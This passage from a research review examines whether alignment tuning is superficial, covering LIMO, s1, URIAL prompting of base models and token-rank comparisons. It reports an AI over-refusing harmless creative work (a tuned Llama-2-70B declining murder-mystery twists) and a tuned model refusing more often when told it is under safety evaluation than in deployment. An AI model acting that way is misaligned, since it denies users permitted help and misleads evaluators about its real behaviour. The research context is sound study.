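To see what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of four versions of each model: the base model and versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Format errors leveled off early, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They add that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, but this means little with only four versions of a model, and for mathematics both correlations are very high (r² of 0.98 and 0.93). The different shapes of the reasoning and format error curves are better evidence.

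### Facts newer than the training data

The knowledge claim has to be tested on facts the model can't have learned in pretraining, so Raghavendra and colleagues used their 100 news events, all from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3 8B. Each event came with two questions. A direct question asks for the new fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. A two-step question asks for something that follows from it, such as who that artist's father is.

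They tested the base model and a version already fine-tuned on two-step questions that contained no recent news. They then supplied the news either by further fine-tuning or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Correct answers (%) | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Tuned version, direct | Tuned version, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
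| After fine-tuning on the news | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct questions were also the training prompts, so the high scores after fine-tuning on the news partly measure memorization. On the two-step questions, which are a fairer test, the base model rose from 12% to 37% and the tuned version from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning had therefore added facts that the models could combine with older knowledge. This refutes the claim that models learn their knowledge entirely in pretraining, but not LIMA's claim that they learn it "almost entirely" then.

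The last row of the table shows a different effect of fine-tuning. The prompt included the event, so both models could have answered a direct question by reading, but the base model answered only 49% correctly, against 86% for the tuned version. Fine-tuning on other questions had taught the tuned model to use the fact it was given.

### Why a rising score is ambiguous

The reading test also shows why the hypothesis is compatible with slow improvement from more data, which critics treat as a refutation. A base model can have everything it needs for an answer and still fail half the time, and training can then raise its score a great deal by making it use what it has. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models either improve their reasoning during post-training or learn to apply it effectively.

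In mathematics, too, a score can rise sharply without the model learning a new step. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, so it solves the problem in about 33% of attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 77% of attempts, more than double the earlier rate, although it could already do every step and sometimes put them together. But a model that learned a missing step from the training data could show the same rise. One can't distinguish these cases using the learning curve alone, so one has to examine the model before training, for example by sampling it many times.

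Rapid improvement is ambiguous too, because a small dataset can teach new behaviors as well as elicit existing ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point out that "a few examples are enough" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what score counts as enough.

### LIMO and s1

In early 2025 two groups applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics, both fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions with long worked solutions by Google's Gemini. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 800 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models.

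| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 800 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7% → 50.0% | 16.5% → 63.3% |
| MATH500 (competition problems), before and after | 84.0% → 92.6% | 79.4% → 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 after training on a larger set | 53.3% (59,000 examples) | 50.2% (114,000 examples from another source) |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the two groups' figures for the same starting model differ by about ten points, but the gains are much larger. s1 reached 56.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues made it think longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. LIMO also did reasonably well on the newer 2025 AIME, where an earlier version trained on 817 examples scored 44.6%, according to the project's own page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025).

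Muennighoff and colleagues compare their result to LIMA's. They think pretraining exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and fine-tuning "just activates" an ability it already had. It fits this view that, by their own grading, only 53.6% of the solutions in their training set are correct. A model that gains more than 20 points from such data is probably learning how to work through a problem, and not much mathematics. Ye and colleagues also considered how solutions were written when selecting them for LIMO, using a ranking formula that rewarded length and the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

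But neither experiment started from a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the results show what a thousand more examples can do for a tuned model, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training. The examples are also much longer than LIMA's, which averaged 750 tokens. LIMO's training allowed solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, written by stronger models.

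More data still helped. In LIMO's own tests, 400 examples raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.5%, and 2,000 examples raised it to 69.6%. DeepSeek trained a model on 800,000 solutions, also with SFT alone, and it scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues say it's an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that.

There is little evidence that a smaller set is actually better. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theory of when it should be, and its table lists 56.7% for s1's 1,000 examples against 53.3% for the full 59,000. But the higher figure comes from the version of s1 that was made to think longer. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested both sets under the same conditions, the scores were 50.0% with the 1,000 examples and 53.3% with the full set, a difference of one problem. The theory also predicts that more data should win on the hardest AIME problems, and the published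 scores are consistent with that.

### Retesting the small datasets

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at which problems the small datasets help with. They sorted the 2024 AIME problems into four levels of difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets of 50 to 20,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

On medium problems, about 500 long solutions were enough to raise accuracy from roughly 10% to 90%. The branch of mathematics they came from made no difference, and a model trained only on algebra could improve in every branch. Shorter solutions, or Gemini's in place of R1's, helped less. These results suggest that models learned a way of working from the examples, with long exploration and frequent checking. The 90% figure is partly a result of the method, though, because Sun and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels based on how well existing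 models did, including LIMO and s1.1, a later version of s1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1 as the same recipe with R1's solutions in place of Gemini's.

On hard problems, by contrast, small datasets brought accuracy to about 25%. Accuracy then rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size and levelled off near 65%, even for models trained on 114,000 or a million solutions. A model trained with reinforcement learning and another that could run code both scored higher. Every model tested did badly on the few hardest problems.

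Sun and colleagues explain the slow progress on hard problems with reasoning much like the five-step calculation. They split one geometry problem into four sub-questions and gave each to LIMO's model eight times. The model answered them correctly in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts. The product of these rates is 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in 12.5% of attempts. QwQ-32B, which had far more post-training, got the last sub-question right 87.5% of the time and the whole problem 75% of the time. Given several attempts at each problem, the models trained on small datasets could solve about as many AIME problems as DeepSeek-R1. Much of what the extra training added was therefore reliability. This doesn't settle whether the first thousand examples created anything, because all the models compared had been trained on long solutions.

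Sun and colleagues disagree with both groups about how much the selection of examples matters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on the AIME, against 50.0% for the ones they selected. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a carefully built set and a random one differed by about one point. They sampled each problem eight times, which makes their averages steadier. They also used R1's solutions throughout, and careful selection may matter less when all the solutions are good.

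Benchmark scores can also hide weaknesses in models trained on very little data. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models recover after their reasoning goes off course, and LIMO's model was the worst at this despite decent scores when working alone. In a follow-up with 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models, those trained on 600 or 800 selected examples were not always worse at recovering. But versions of them saved at different points in training recovered at very different rates, even though their benchmark scores were similar. Recovery rates hardly varied for models trained on more than 8,000 examples, so the extra data had made their behavior more consistent.

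### The same examples with different starting models

If fine-tuning mainly brings out existing ability, the same examples should work well on some starting models and poorly on others. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 800 LIMO examples as Qwen2.5, which shares its architecture. The older model scored 9.2% on the 2024 AIME and 65.2% on MATH500, while Qwen2.5 scored 63.3% and 95.6%.

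They attribute the gap to the better mathematics and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, but don't say how much mathematics it included. As an example of the trend toward more mathematics in pretraining, they cite Llama 3, with 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning data, about twice the 1.8 trillion they report for all of Llama 2's training data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both Qwen models had also been through post-training, which had probably changed between versions too. But it's strong evidence that the ability to solve these problems didn't come from the 800 examples.

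Model size also matters. After fine-tuning on LIMO's examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored only 2.5% on the AIME, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.3%. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, with various changes to the prompts, and the model's AIME scores mostly stayed below 10%. Sun and colleagues suggest that one reason Llama models might respond less is that they lack the habits of checking their work and backtracking, which Qwen models have before any training of this kind.

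A large dataset can even harm a model that is already strong. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons well, on several sets of solutions. A compact synthetic set improved its results significantly on five of seven benchmarks, while three existing reasoning datasets, two of them with more than 100,000 examples, made it worse. One of these was OpenThoughts-114K, the larger set in LIMO's comparison, where fine-tuning on it had tripled the AIME score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its solutions were probably much better than what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote unaided, but no better than what Qwen3-4B could already write.

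## Getting assistant behavior from an untuned model by prompting

Even a thousand training examples can teach a model something new, so fine-tuning is an imperfect way to find out what a base model could already do. Prompting avoids part of this problem because it doesn't change the weights. In a method called in-context alignment, a developer puts instructions and a few sample answers before the user's question, and the base model continues the text. If the continuation reads like an assistant's answer, the base model could already write such answers given a suitable prompt. This doesn't show how much of the answer came from the prompt.

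The best-known method is URIAL, which Lin and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models. URIAL uses the same three examples for every question, whereas an earlier note, *In-Context Alignment* (2023), prompted an untuned Llama-2-13B with about nine examples retrieved separately for each question.

### The URIAL prompt

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The prompt has three parts, and its fixed portion is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long.

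1. A system prompt introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. It describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, calls for well-structured and engaging answers, rules out harmful content and allows refusals. Lin and colleagues adapted it from the one for Llama-2-chat.
2. Three questions follow with their answers. They ask for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.
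3. The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the sample questions, and then the heading for an answer. The base model writes whatever comes next.

"Restyled" refers to the sample answers. For the question about renewable energy, the changes are as follows.

| | Plain answer | Restyled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | none | a greeting and a sentence that takes up the question |
| Body | "Solar energy, wind energy, …" | five numbered items, each with a name, a colon and an explanation |
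| Ending | none | a short summary and an invitation to ask more |

The refusal is restyled in a similar way. It expresses sympathy, declines the request, suggests talking to someone trustworthy or reporting the theft, and warns against violence, whereas a plain version would be a one-sentence apology.

The restyled energy answer explains how each source works, while the plain one only lists names, so the examples encourage detail as well as politeness. But they contain almost nothing about other subjects, which means the Bloody Mary recipe that Llama-2-7B gave with this prompt must have come from pretraining.

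### Scores on 1,000 instructions

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions, including LIMA's test prompts, and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six scores.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
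|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 with a few examples in a plain style, and 3.72 when each question came with the most similar examples from a collection of 800,000. So URIAL's three well-written answers on unrelated subjects worked better than relevant examples, although URIAL also had the benefit of a system prompt.

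The remaining gap for Llama-2-7B was almost entirely in safety. URIAL and the tuned version scored 4.29 and 5.00 on safety, respectively, while their other five scores averaged 4.34 and 4.36. A longer prompt with eight examples raised safety to 4.97 but lowered helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08.

The two wins over tuned models are less impressive than they look because Lin and colleagues wrote the sample answers in ChatGPT's style and used GPT-4, which writes in much the same style, to score the results. People also compared 100 pairs of answers for each of the two stronger models. About 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs were ties, and URIAL won about two-thirds of the rest. This is good evidence that the prompted models were about as good as the tuned ones on these instructions, but weaker evidence that they were better.

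Some of the tuned models' failures were unrelated to ability. For example, when asked for a twist for a murder mystery, the tuned Llama-2-70B declined because murder mysteries might cause distress, while the base model prompted with URIAL suggested ten twists.

Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. All the open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics, with or without tuning.

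### What each part of the prompt contributes

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 base models with different parts of the URIAL prompt on 200 of the same instructions and had GPT-4o score the answers.

| What the base model received | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Question with headings | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
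| Headings and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Everything | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The examples matter most. In every combination that Huang and colleagues tried, the smallest model with examples beat the largest one without them. With the examples included, the system prompt mainly affected safety, raising the 7B model's score from 4.17 to 5.00 while slightly reducing its helpfulness.

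A model mostly picks up the manner of the example answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, altered the three examples and measured the effect on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first questions, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with the intact examples, 6.94 with only the answers, and 5.90 with only the questions. It scored 5.04 when the answers were paired with the wrong questions, and 4.13 when the answers came from quite different kinds of task. The small difference from removing the questions fits the style claim well, because a model can pick up a style from an answer without knowing the question.

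The same model scored 6.52 with no examples. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to URIAL's sampling settings, which select the most probable token at each step, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, three examples added only about half a point on this test. They added more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one by GPT-4-Turbo. The base model won about 3% of those comparisons without examples and 8% with URIAL. A base model can therefore perform poorly in a plain template partly because of the sampling settings, and experiments that don't report their settings are hard to compare.

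### One tuned answer and several base answers

A prompted base model and its tuned version can get the same quality score while giving different answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the answers themselves in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They used 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data, such as who the greatest woman in history is. For each question, they sampled five answers from Llama-2-7B and five from its tuned version.

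On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. The tuned model's answers averaged 412 words, were much more likely to present both sides, and resembled each other more. Lake and colleagues conclude that the tuned model puts into one answer what the base model spreads over several. Using borrowed terms, they describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism (variety across answers) to Overton pluralism (variety within an answer).

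They then checked whether tuning had removed useful material. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the tuned answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with a lot of uncovered content were mostly unhelpful, so the comparison gave little sign of a loss. But GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so it may underrate the kinds of answer that tuning discourages.

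Whether this gathering counts as reweighting depends on whether the behavior is taken to be the individual points or the whole answer. The individual points were common in the base model's samples, but long answers combining them were rare. Qu's small models raise the same difficulty, since they could perform every step of a task and still never produce the whole solution.

### Imitating a particular tuned answer

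Lake and colleagues also tested how closely a prompted base model can imitate its tuned version. They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out very common words, and measured the overlap of two answers *A* and *B* as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For each tuned answer, they drew five samples from the base model and kept the highest overlap. They compared this with the average overlap between two tuned answers to the same question, reasoning that a base model is unlikely to match the tuned model better than the tuned model matches itself. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the controversial questions.

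| Prompt for the base model | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the tuned model | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Similar questions, answered by the tuned model | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the tuned model, plus summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Two tuned answers had an average overlap of 0.36. On the open-ended questions, the strongest prompts did even better, with 0.33 against 0.34. Lake and colleagues infer that base models can reproduce the behavior of tuned models without fine-tuning.

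The strongest result, in the last row of the table, has a serious flaw because the prompt included GPT-4's summary of the tuned model's own answer to the test question, placed just before the base model wrote its answer. In the prompt's renewable energy example, the summary lists solar, wind and other sources, and the sample answer expands on them one by one. A base model given such a summary doesn't need to decide what to include, which is a large part of answering an open-ended question. Without the summary, the best figure on the controversial questions is 0.27.

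The comparison also favors the base model because it compares the best of five samples with an average. When both are measured the same way, the figures with the summary are 0.25 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues themselves propose that a model has a capacity if a prompt can evoke it consistently, and one success in five samples isn't very consistent.

Word overlap is also a crude measure. It ignores word order, and such programs discard common words, usually including "not", so two answers that contradict each other could get a perfect score. As a check, GPT-4 rated 30 imitations from each dataset on a scale of 0 to 2, where 2 means that both content and format match. The averages were 1.73 on the open-ended questions and 1.40 on the controversial ones, which suggests the overlap figures reflect a real resemblance.

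Despite these objections, the results support the more modest conclusion that a fixed page of text accounts for most of the resemblance Lake and colleagues achieved. The ordinary URIAL prompt, which contains nothing written by the tuned model, raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.24, and everything they added afterwards raised it by another 0.07. The experiments covered only 7-billion-parameter models and questions that call for prose, not coding or mathematics.

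### Newer models and harder tasks

URIAL's results hold up less well on newer models. Zhao and colleagues compared it with official tuned versions on MT-Bench, for both the first answer and the answer to a follow-up question.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
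| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

For the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had used, URIAL still scores higher than the tuned versions on the first turn, but it scores lower in every other comparison. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score rose by about 1.6 points for the tuned 70B model and by 0.1 for the prompted base model.

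This could mean that post-training had begun to add more, or that the prompt suits the models its designers wrote it for. Zhao and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because they found that extra examples chosen for one model often didn't help another.

The low second-turn scores are partly due to the prompt, since none of URIAL's examples has a follow-up question. Lin and colleagues had taken one successful conversation, about the Bloody Mary, as a sign that conversational ability comes largely from the base model. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added three new two-turn ones, the score reached 6.71, a little over half of the way from 5.31 to the tuned model's 7.73. LIMA had shown a similar sensitivity in fine-tuning, where adding 30 dialogues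 to the training data made a large difference.

Adding more examples of the usual kind soon stopped helping. The prompts for Llama-3.1-8B held up to 250 examples, but first-turn scores leveled off after 10 to 30. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, and the best raised the first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more selected examples brought it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. They selected these examples by their effect on MT-Bench, the same benchmark used to measure the improvement, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Still, the improvement shows why a failure of in-context alignment proves little, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

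Comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples is fairer than comparing a prompted model with official tuned models, whose training is much more extensive. With up to 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 almost the same first-turn scores. With more examples, fine-tuning kept improving. It was also clearly better on the second turn, even though the training examples had only one turn. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned something general about answering users, whereas the prompted one closely followed the pattern of the examples in its prompt.

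The gaps also vary by subject, much as Lin and colleagues had warned. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on mathematics, while its tuned version scored 7.85 and 7.35. On science and technology questions, the gap was only about one point.

Huang and colleagues found the clearest failure on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. These are the average percentages of correct results for Llama-2-70B.

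| Version of Llama-2-70B | IFEval average |
|---|---|
| Base model, no added prompt | 30.9% |
| Base model with URIAL | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 56,000 Alpaca examples | 43.5% |
| Official tuned version | 45.5% |

URIAL made answers far more pleasant to read but didn't help models follow exact instructions, and the 7B model did worse with it (20.6%, against 26.5% without it). The prompt may push a model toward its own numbered layout when the user has asked for something else. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples didn't help either, so the claim that a few examples are enough fails here for both prompting and fine-tuning.

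The prompted models beat the officially tuned versions on two other tests. On factual questions, Llama-2-70B answered 42% correctly with no added prompt, 34% with URIAL and 29% after official tuning. However, the scoring looks for the answer in the first sentence, which penalizes a polite opening. On a 100-sample test of the separate steps in using software tools, the 13B and 70B models with URIAL beat their tuned versions by nearly six points. This is some evidence against treating all agent-like work as an exception, at least for models as old as Llama 2.

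### Instruction data inside base models

If a base model's training data included chat transcripts or instruction datasets, a short prompt may only be eliciting behavior the model learned through training that other developers would call fine-tuning.

Some of this exposure is accidental. The training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base came only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added deliberately, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example.

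Other developers add such data deliberately. The base model in *Olmo 3* goes through a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, which include the following.

| Type of data in the midtraining mix | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and responses from an SFT dataset (Tülu 3) | 1.1 billion | 1.1% |
| Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions | 5.0 billion | 5.0% |
| Reasoning traces, many of them by other models | 8.3 billion | 8.3% |
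| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 13.9% |

The SFT portion alone has 1.45 million documents, more than a thousand times the number of examples in LIMA. The developers replaced the usual chat markers with blank lines, so the text looks less like a chat log, but its content is the same. Their stated purpose was to prepare the model for post-training. They also fine-tuned trial versions of the base model to check that a candidate mix helped after tuning, so they chose this base model partly for how well it responds to tuning.

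*FineInstructions* (2026) turned ordinary documents into pairs of instructions and answers, and pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on nothing else, using up to about 300 billion tokens. These are still base models by the usual definition, because they were trained only to predict text. But if they answer questions without being tuned, that would not show what a model learns from ordinary documents.

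For a model like this, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes true almost entirely because of how the training stages are labeled. If developers move a million SFT examples into an earlier stage, the model learns to be an assistant "during pretraining", and later tuning has less to add. A successful URIAL prompt would still show that the model had the behavior before post-training began, but not that the behavior arises from predicting human writing, which is the claim that makes the hypothesis interesting.

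Exposure to chat data during pretraining probably doesn't explain all the published results, though how much it affects them is uncertain. Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 ends in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT transcripts can't account for URIAL's success with that model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, newer models didn't respond better to the prompt, although we would expect them to if exposure to chat data were the main reason it works. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered plain questions less often than the other base models, even though its data included answers from OpenAI models.

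Exposure to instruction data doesn't turn a base model into a finished assistant either. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes a small pilot study comparing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with its tuned version on the same prompts. The base model's responses averaged 433 tokens and the tuned model's 31. The tuned model also refused more often, by 34 percentage points when the prompt described a safety evaluation and by 19 when it described real deployment. The base model had been more cautious in the deployment setting, and post-training reversed that pattern. The base model had no sample answers to follow, so a URIAL-style prompt might have narrowed these differences.

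A direct test would be to train two copies of a base model, one with instruction data in its midtraining mix and the other with web text instead, and then give both the URIAL prompt. The Olmo 3 team already runs small comparisons of this kind to choose its data. They train one copy on five billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with an equal amount of web text, train another on web text alone, and compare their benchmark scores.

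## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked directly for the places where a tuned model's text departs from what its base model would have written, which a score for a whole answer doesn't show. This experiment led them to URIAL. A base model and its tuned version share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare their next-token predictions at every position in an answer.

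### Base rank

The comparison follows an answer by the tuned model.

1. The tuned model answers a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and everything the tuned model wrote before that position.
3. The base model's probabilities put the whole vocabulary in order.
4. The base rank is the place of the tuned model's token in that order.

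Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more. They ran 1,000 instructions through Llama-2-7B and its chat version.

| Position | Base rank | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or more | 7.8% |

They also compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2 with its chat version, Llama 2 with Vicuna (tuned by SFT alone), and Mistral with its instruction-tuned version. They put the shifted share at 5–7% in these pairs, a little below the figure in the table.

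The shifted tokens mostly related to style or safety. They often included "However", "Here", "To", "cannot", "Thank" at the start of an answer, "sorry" in refusals, and the first part of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's at "Chihuahua" and at most of the details of the dog's size.

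The differences also shrank as answers went on. The base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose toward 1 near the end, and that token's average rank in the base model's predictions fell below 5 soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment fine-tuning mainly teaches an assistant's language style, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

### Why the two models agree so often

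In this test the tuned model writes the whole answer, and the base model only predicts each next token. Llama-2-7B can continue fluently from "Thank you for asking! The", but "Thank" is one of the shifted tokens, so the model would seldom have begun that way on its own. By the middle of an answer, its context includes a polite opening, a layout and several finished points. This text guides the base model much as URIAL's sample answers do, except that the tuned model wrote it for the question being answered.

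The test still provides evidence about the base model's knowledge. If the base model ranks "Chihuahua" first before the answer has named the breed, it probably already contained the fact. Later mentions are much weaker evidence, because the base model can copy the name from the text. The overall percentages combine first and later mentions.

The convergence late in an answer also has a cause unrelated to tuning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many next tokens are plausible at each step. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that chose evenly among five tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 5. In both base and tuned models, it usually fell as the models continued their own text and grew more certain of the next token, even when the prompt was random characters. When they replaced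 the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Two models that are both nearly certain of the next token will usually agree on it, so small differences late in an answer don't show that tuning left the model's behavior there unchanged.

High agreement is also common between models of very different ability. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with less than a twentieth as many parameters. After the opening, the small model's first choice matched the large model's token at about 70–80% of positions. This is close to the 77.7% for Llama 2 and its chat version, but it doesn't show that the small base model knows as much mathematics as the large reasoning model. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict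 from the preceding words, so the kinds of token that shift are better evidence for the style claim than the share that don't.

Base rank also doesn't measure how probable a token is. If tuning raises the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 0.3 to 0.99, the position still counts as unshifted. Yang and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they tested Llama-3-70B and its tuned version on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, with five worked examples in the prompt.

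| Sampling method | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, least likely tokens cut off | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Temperature 1.0, no cutoff | 63.5% | 75.9% |

With cautious sampling, which favors the most probable tokens, the two models scored almost the same. Sampling from the full distributions lowered the base model's score by 14.5 points and the tuned model's by 2.6. Most of the tuned model's advantage under full sampling came from giving less probability to poor tokens, which can happen without any change in base rank.

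### From single tokens to whole answers

A small share of shifted tokens can make a very large difference to the probability of an answer. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens has 12 shifted positions, or 6%, and the base model gives the tuned model's token a probability of 0.05 at each of them. The probability that the base model would write all 12 is

$$0.05^{12} \approx 2 \times 10^{-16}$$

Even if the base model were certain to match the other 188 tokens, it would write this answer about once in four quadrillion attempts. If the tuned model gives each of the 12 tokens a probability of 0.9, it writes all of them 28% of the time.

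The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is likewise the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the answers the tuned model writes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) includes a short proof. In the example, each shifted position contributes at least 2.4, so the total is at least 28.5 if the tuned model's answers are typically like this one. A total of 28.5 averages only 0.14 per token over 200 tokens, but it exceeds 26.6, the upper bound on the divergence from choosing the best of a trillion samples.

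But the calculation exaggerates the change in behavior, because the exact wording of even an ordinary reply is improbable. A base model that opens with "Good question" instead of "Thank you for asking" may go on to give an equally good answer. The same share of shifted tokens could reflect a cosmetic change or a profound one, depending on how replies continue from the tokens that are more likely under the base model.

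A single token can determine whether a model refuses a request. For example, a tuned model might open with "I cannot" where the base model would have written "Sure". The comparison may count only one or two shifted tokens in that refusal, because a base model that has just read "I cannot" will usually continue with a refusal too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety tuning in general acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response.

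The branching factor, the effective number of plausible tokens at each step, measures variety across possible answers, not just along one wording. Yang and colleagues found that tuning typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. Halving it at every step of a 100-token answer divides the effective number of answers by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Much of the lost variety was probably in phrasing or in text that didn't answer the question, but the narrowing is far greater than you would expect from the "5–7% of tokens" figure.

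In one post-training pipeline that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. In the OLMo-2 models, SFT caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters, but preference training did at 13 billion.

### Training only the output layer

To find out how much of the change is a matter of choosing different tokens, one can let a base model relearn that choice and nothing else. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this with Llama 2. All the layers of the network but the last turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. The output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token. Chen and colleagues froze everything else and trained an addition to that matrix:

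$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained Δ*W* to reproduce the chat model's next-token probabilities, because training on separate example answers could have introduced information the chat model didn't have. The base model still does all the processing of the text, and Δ*W* only changes how the result turns into a choice of token. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

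| Version of Llama-2-7B | Grade-school mathematics | True and informative answers | Toxicity score | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 66% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 | 7% |
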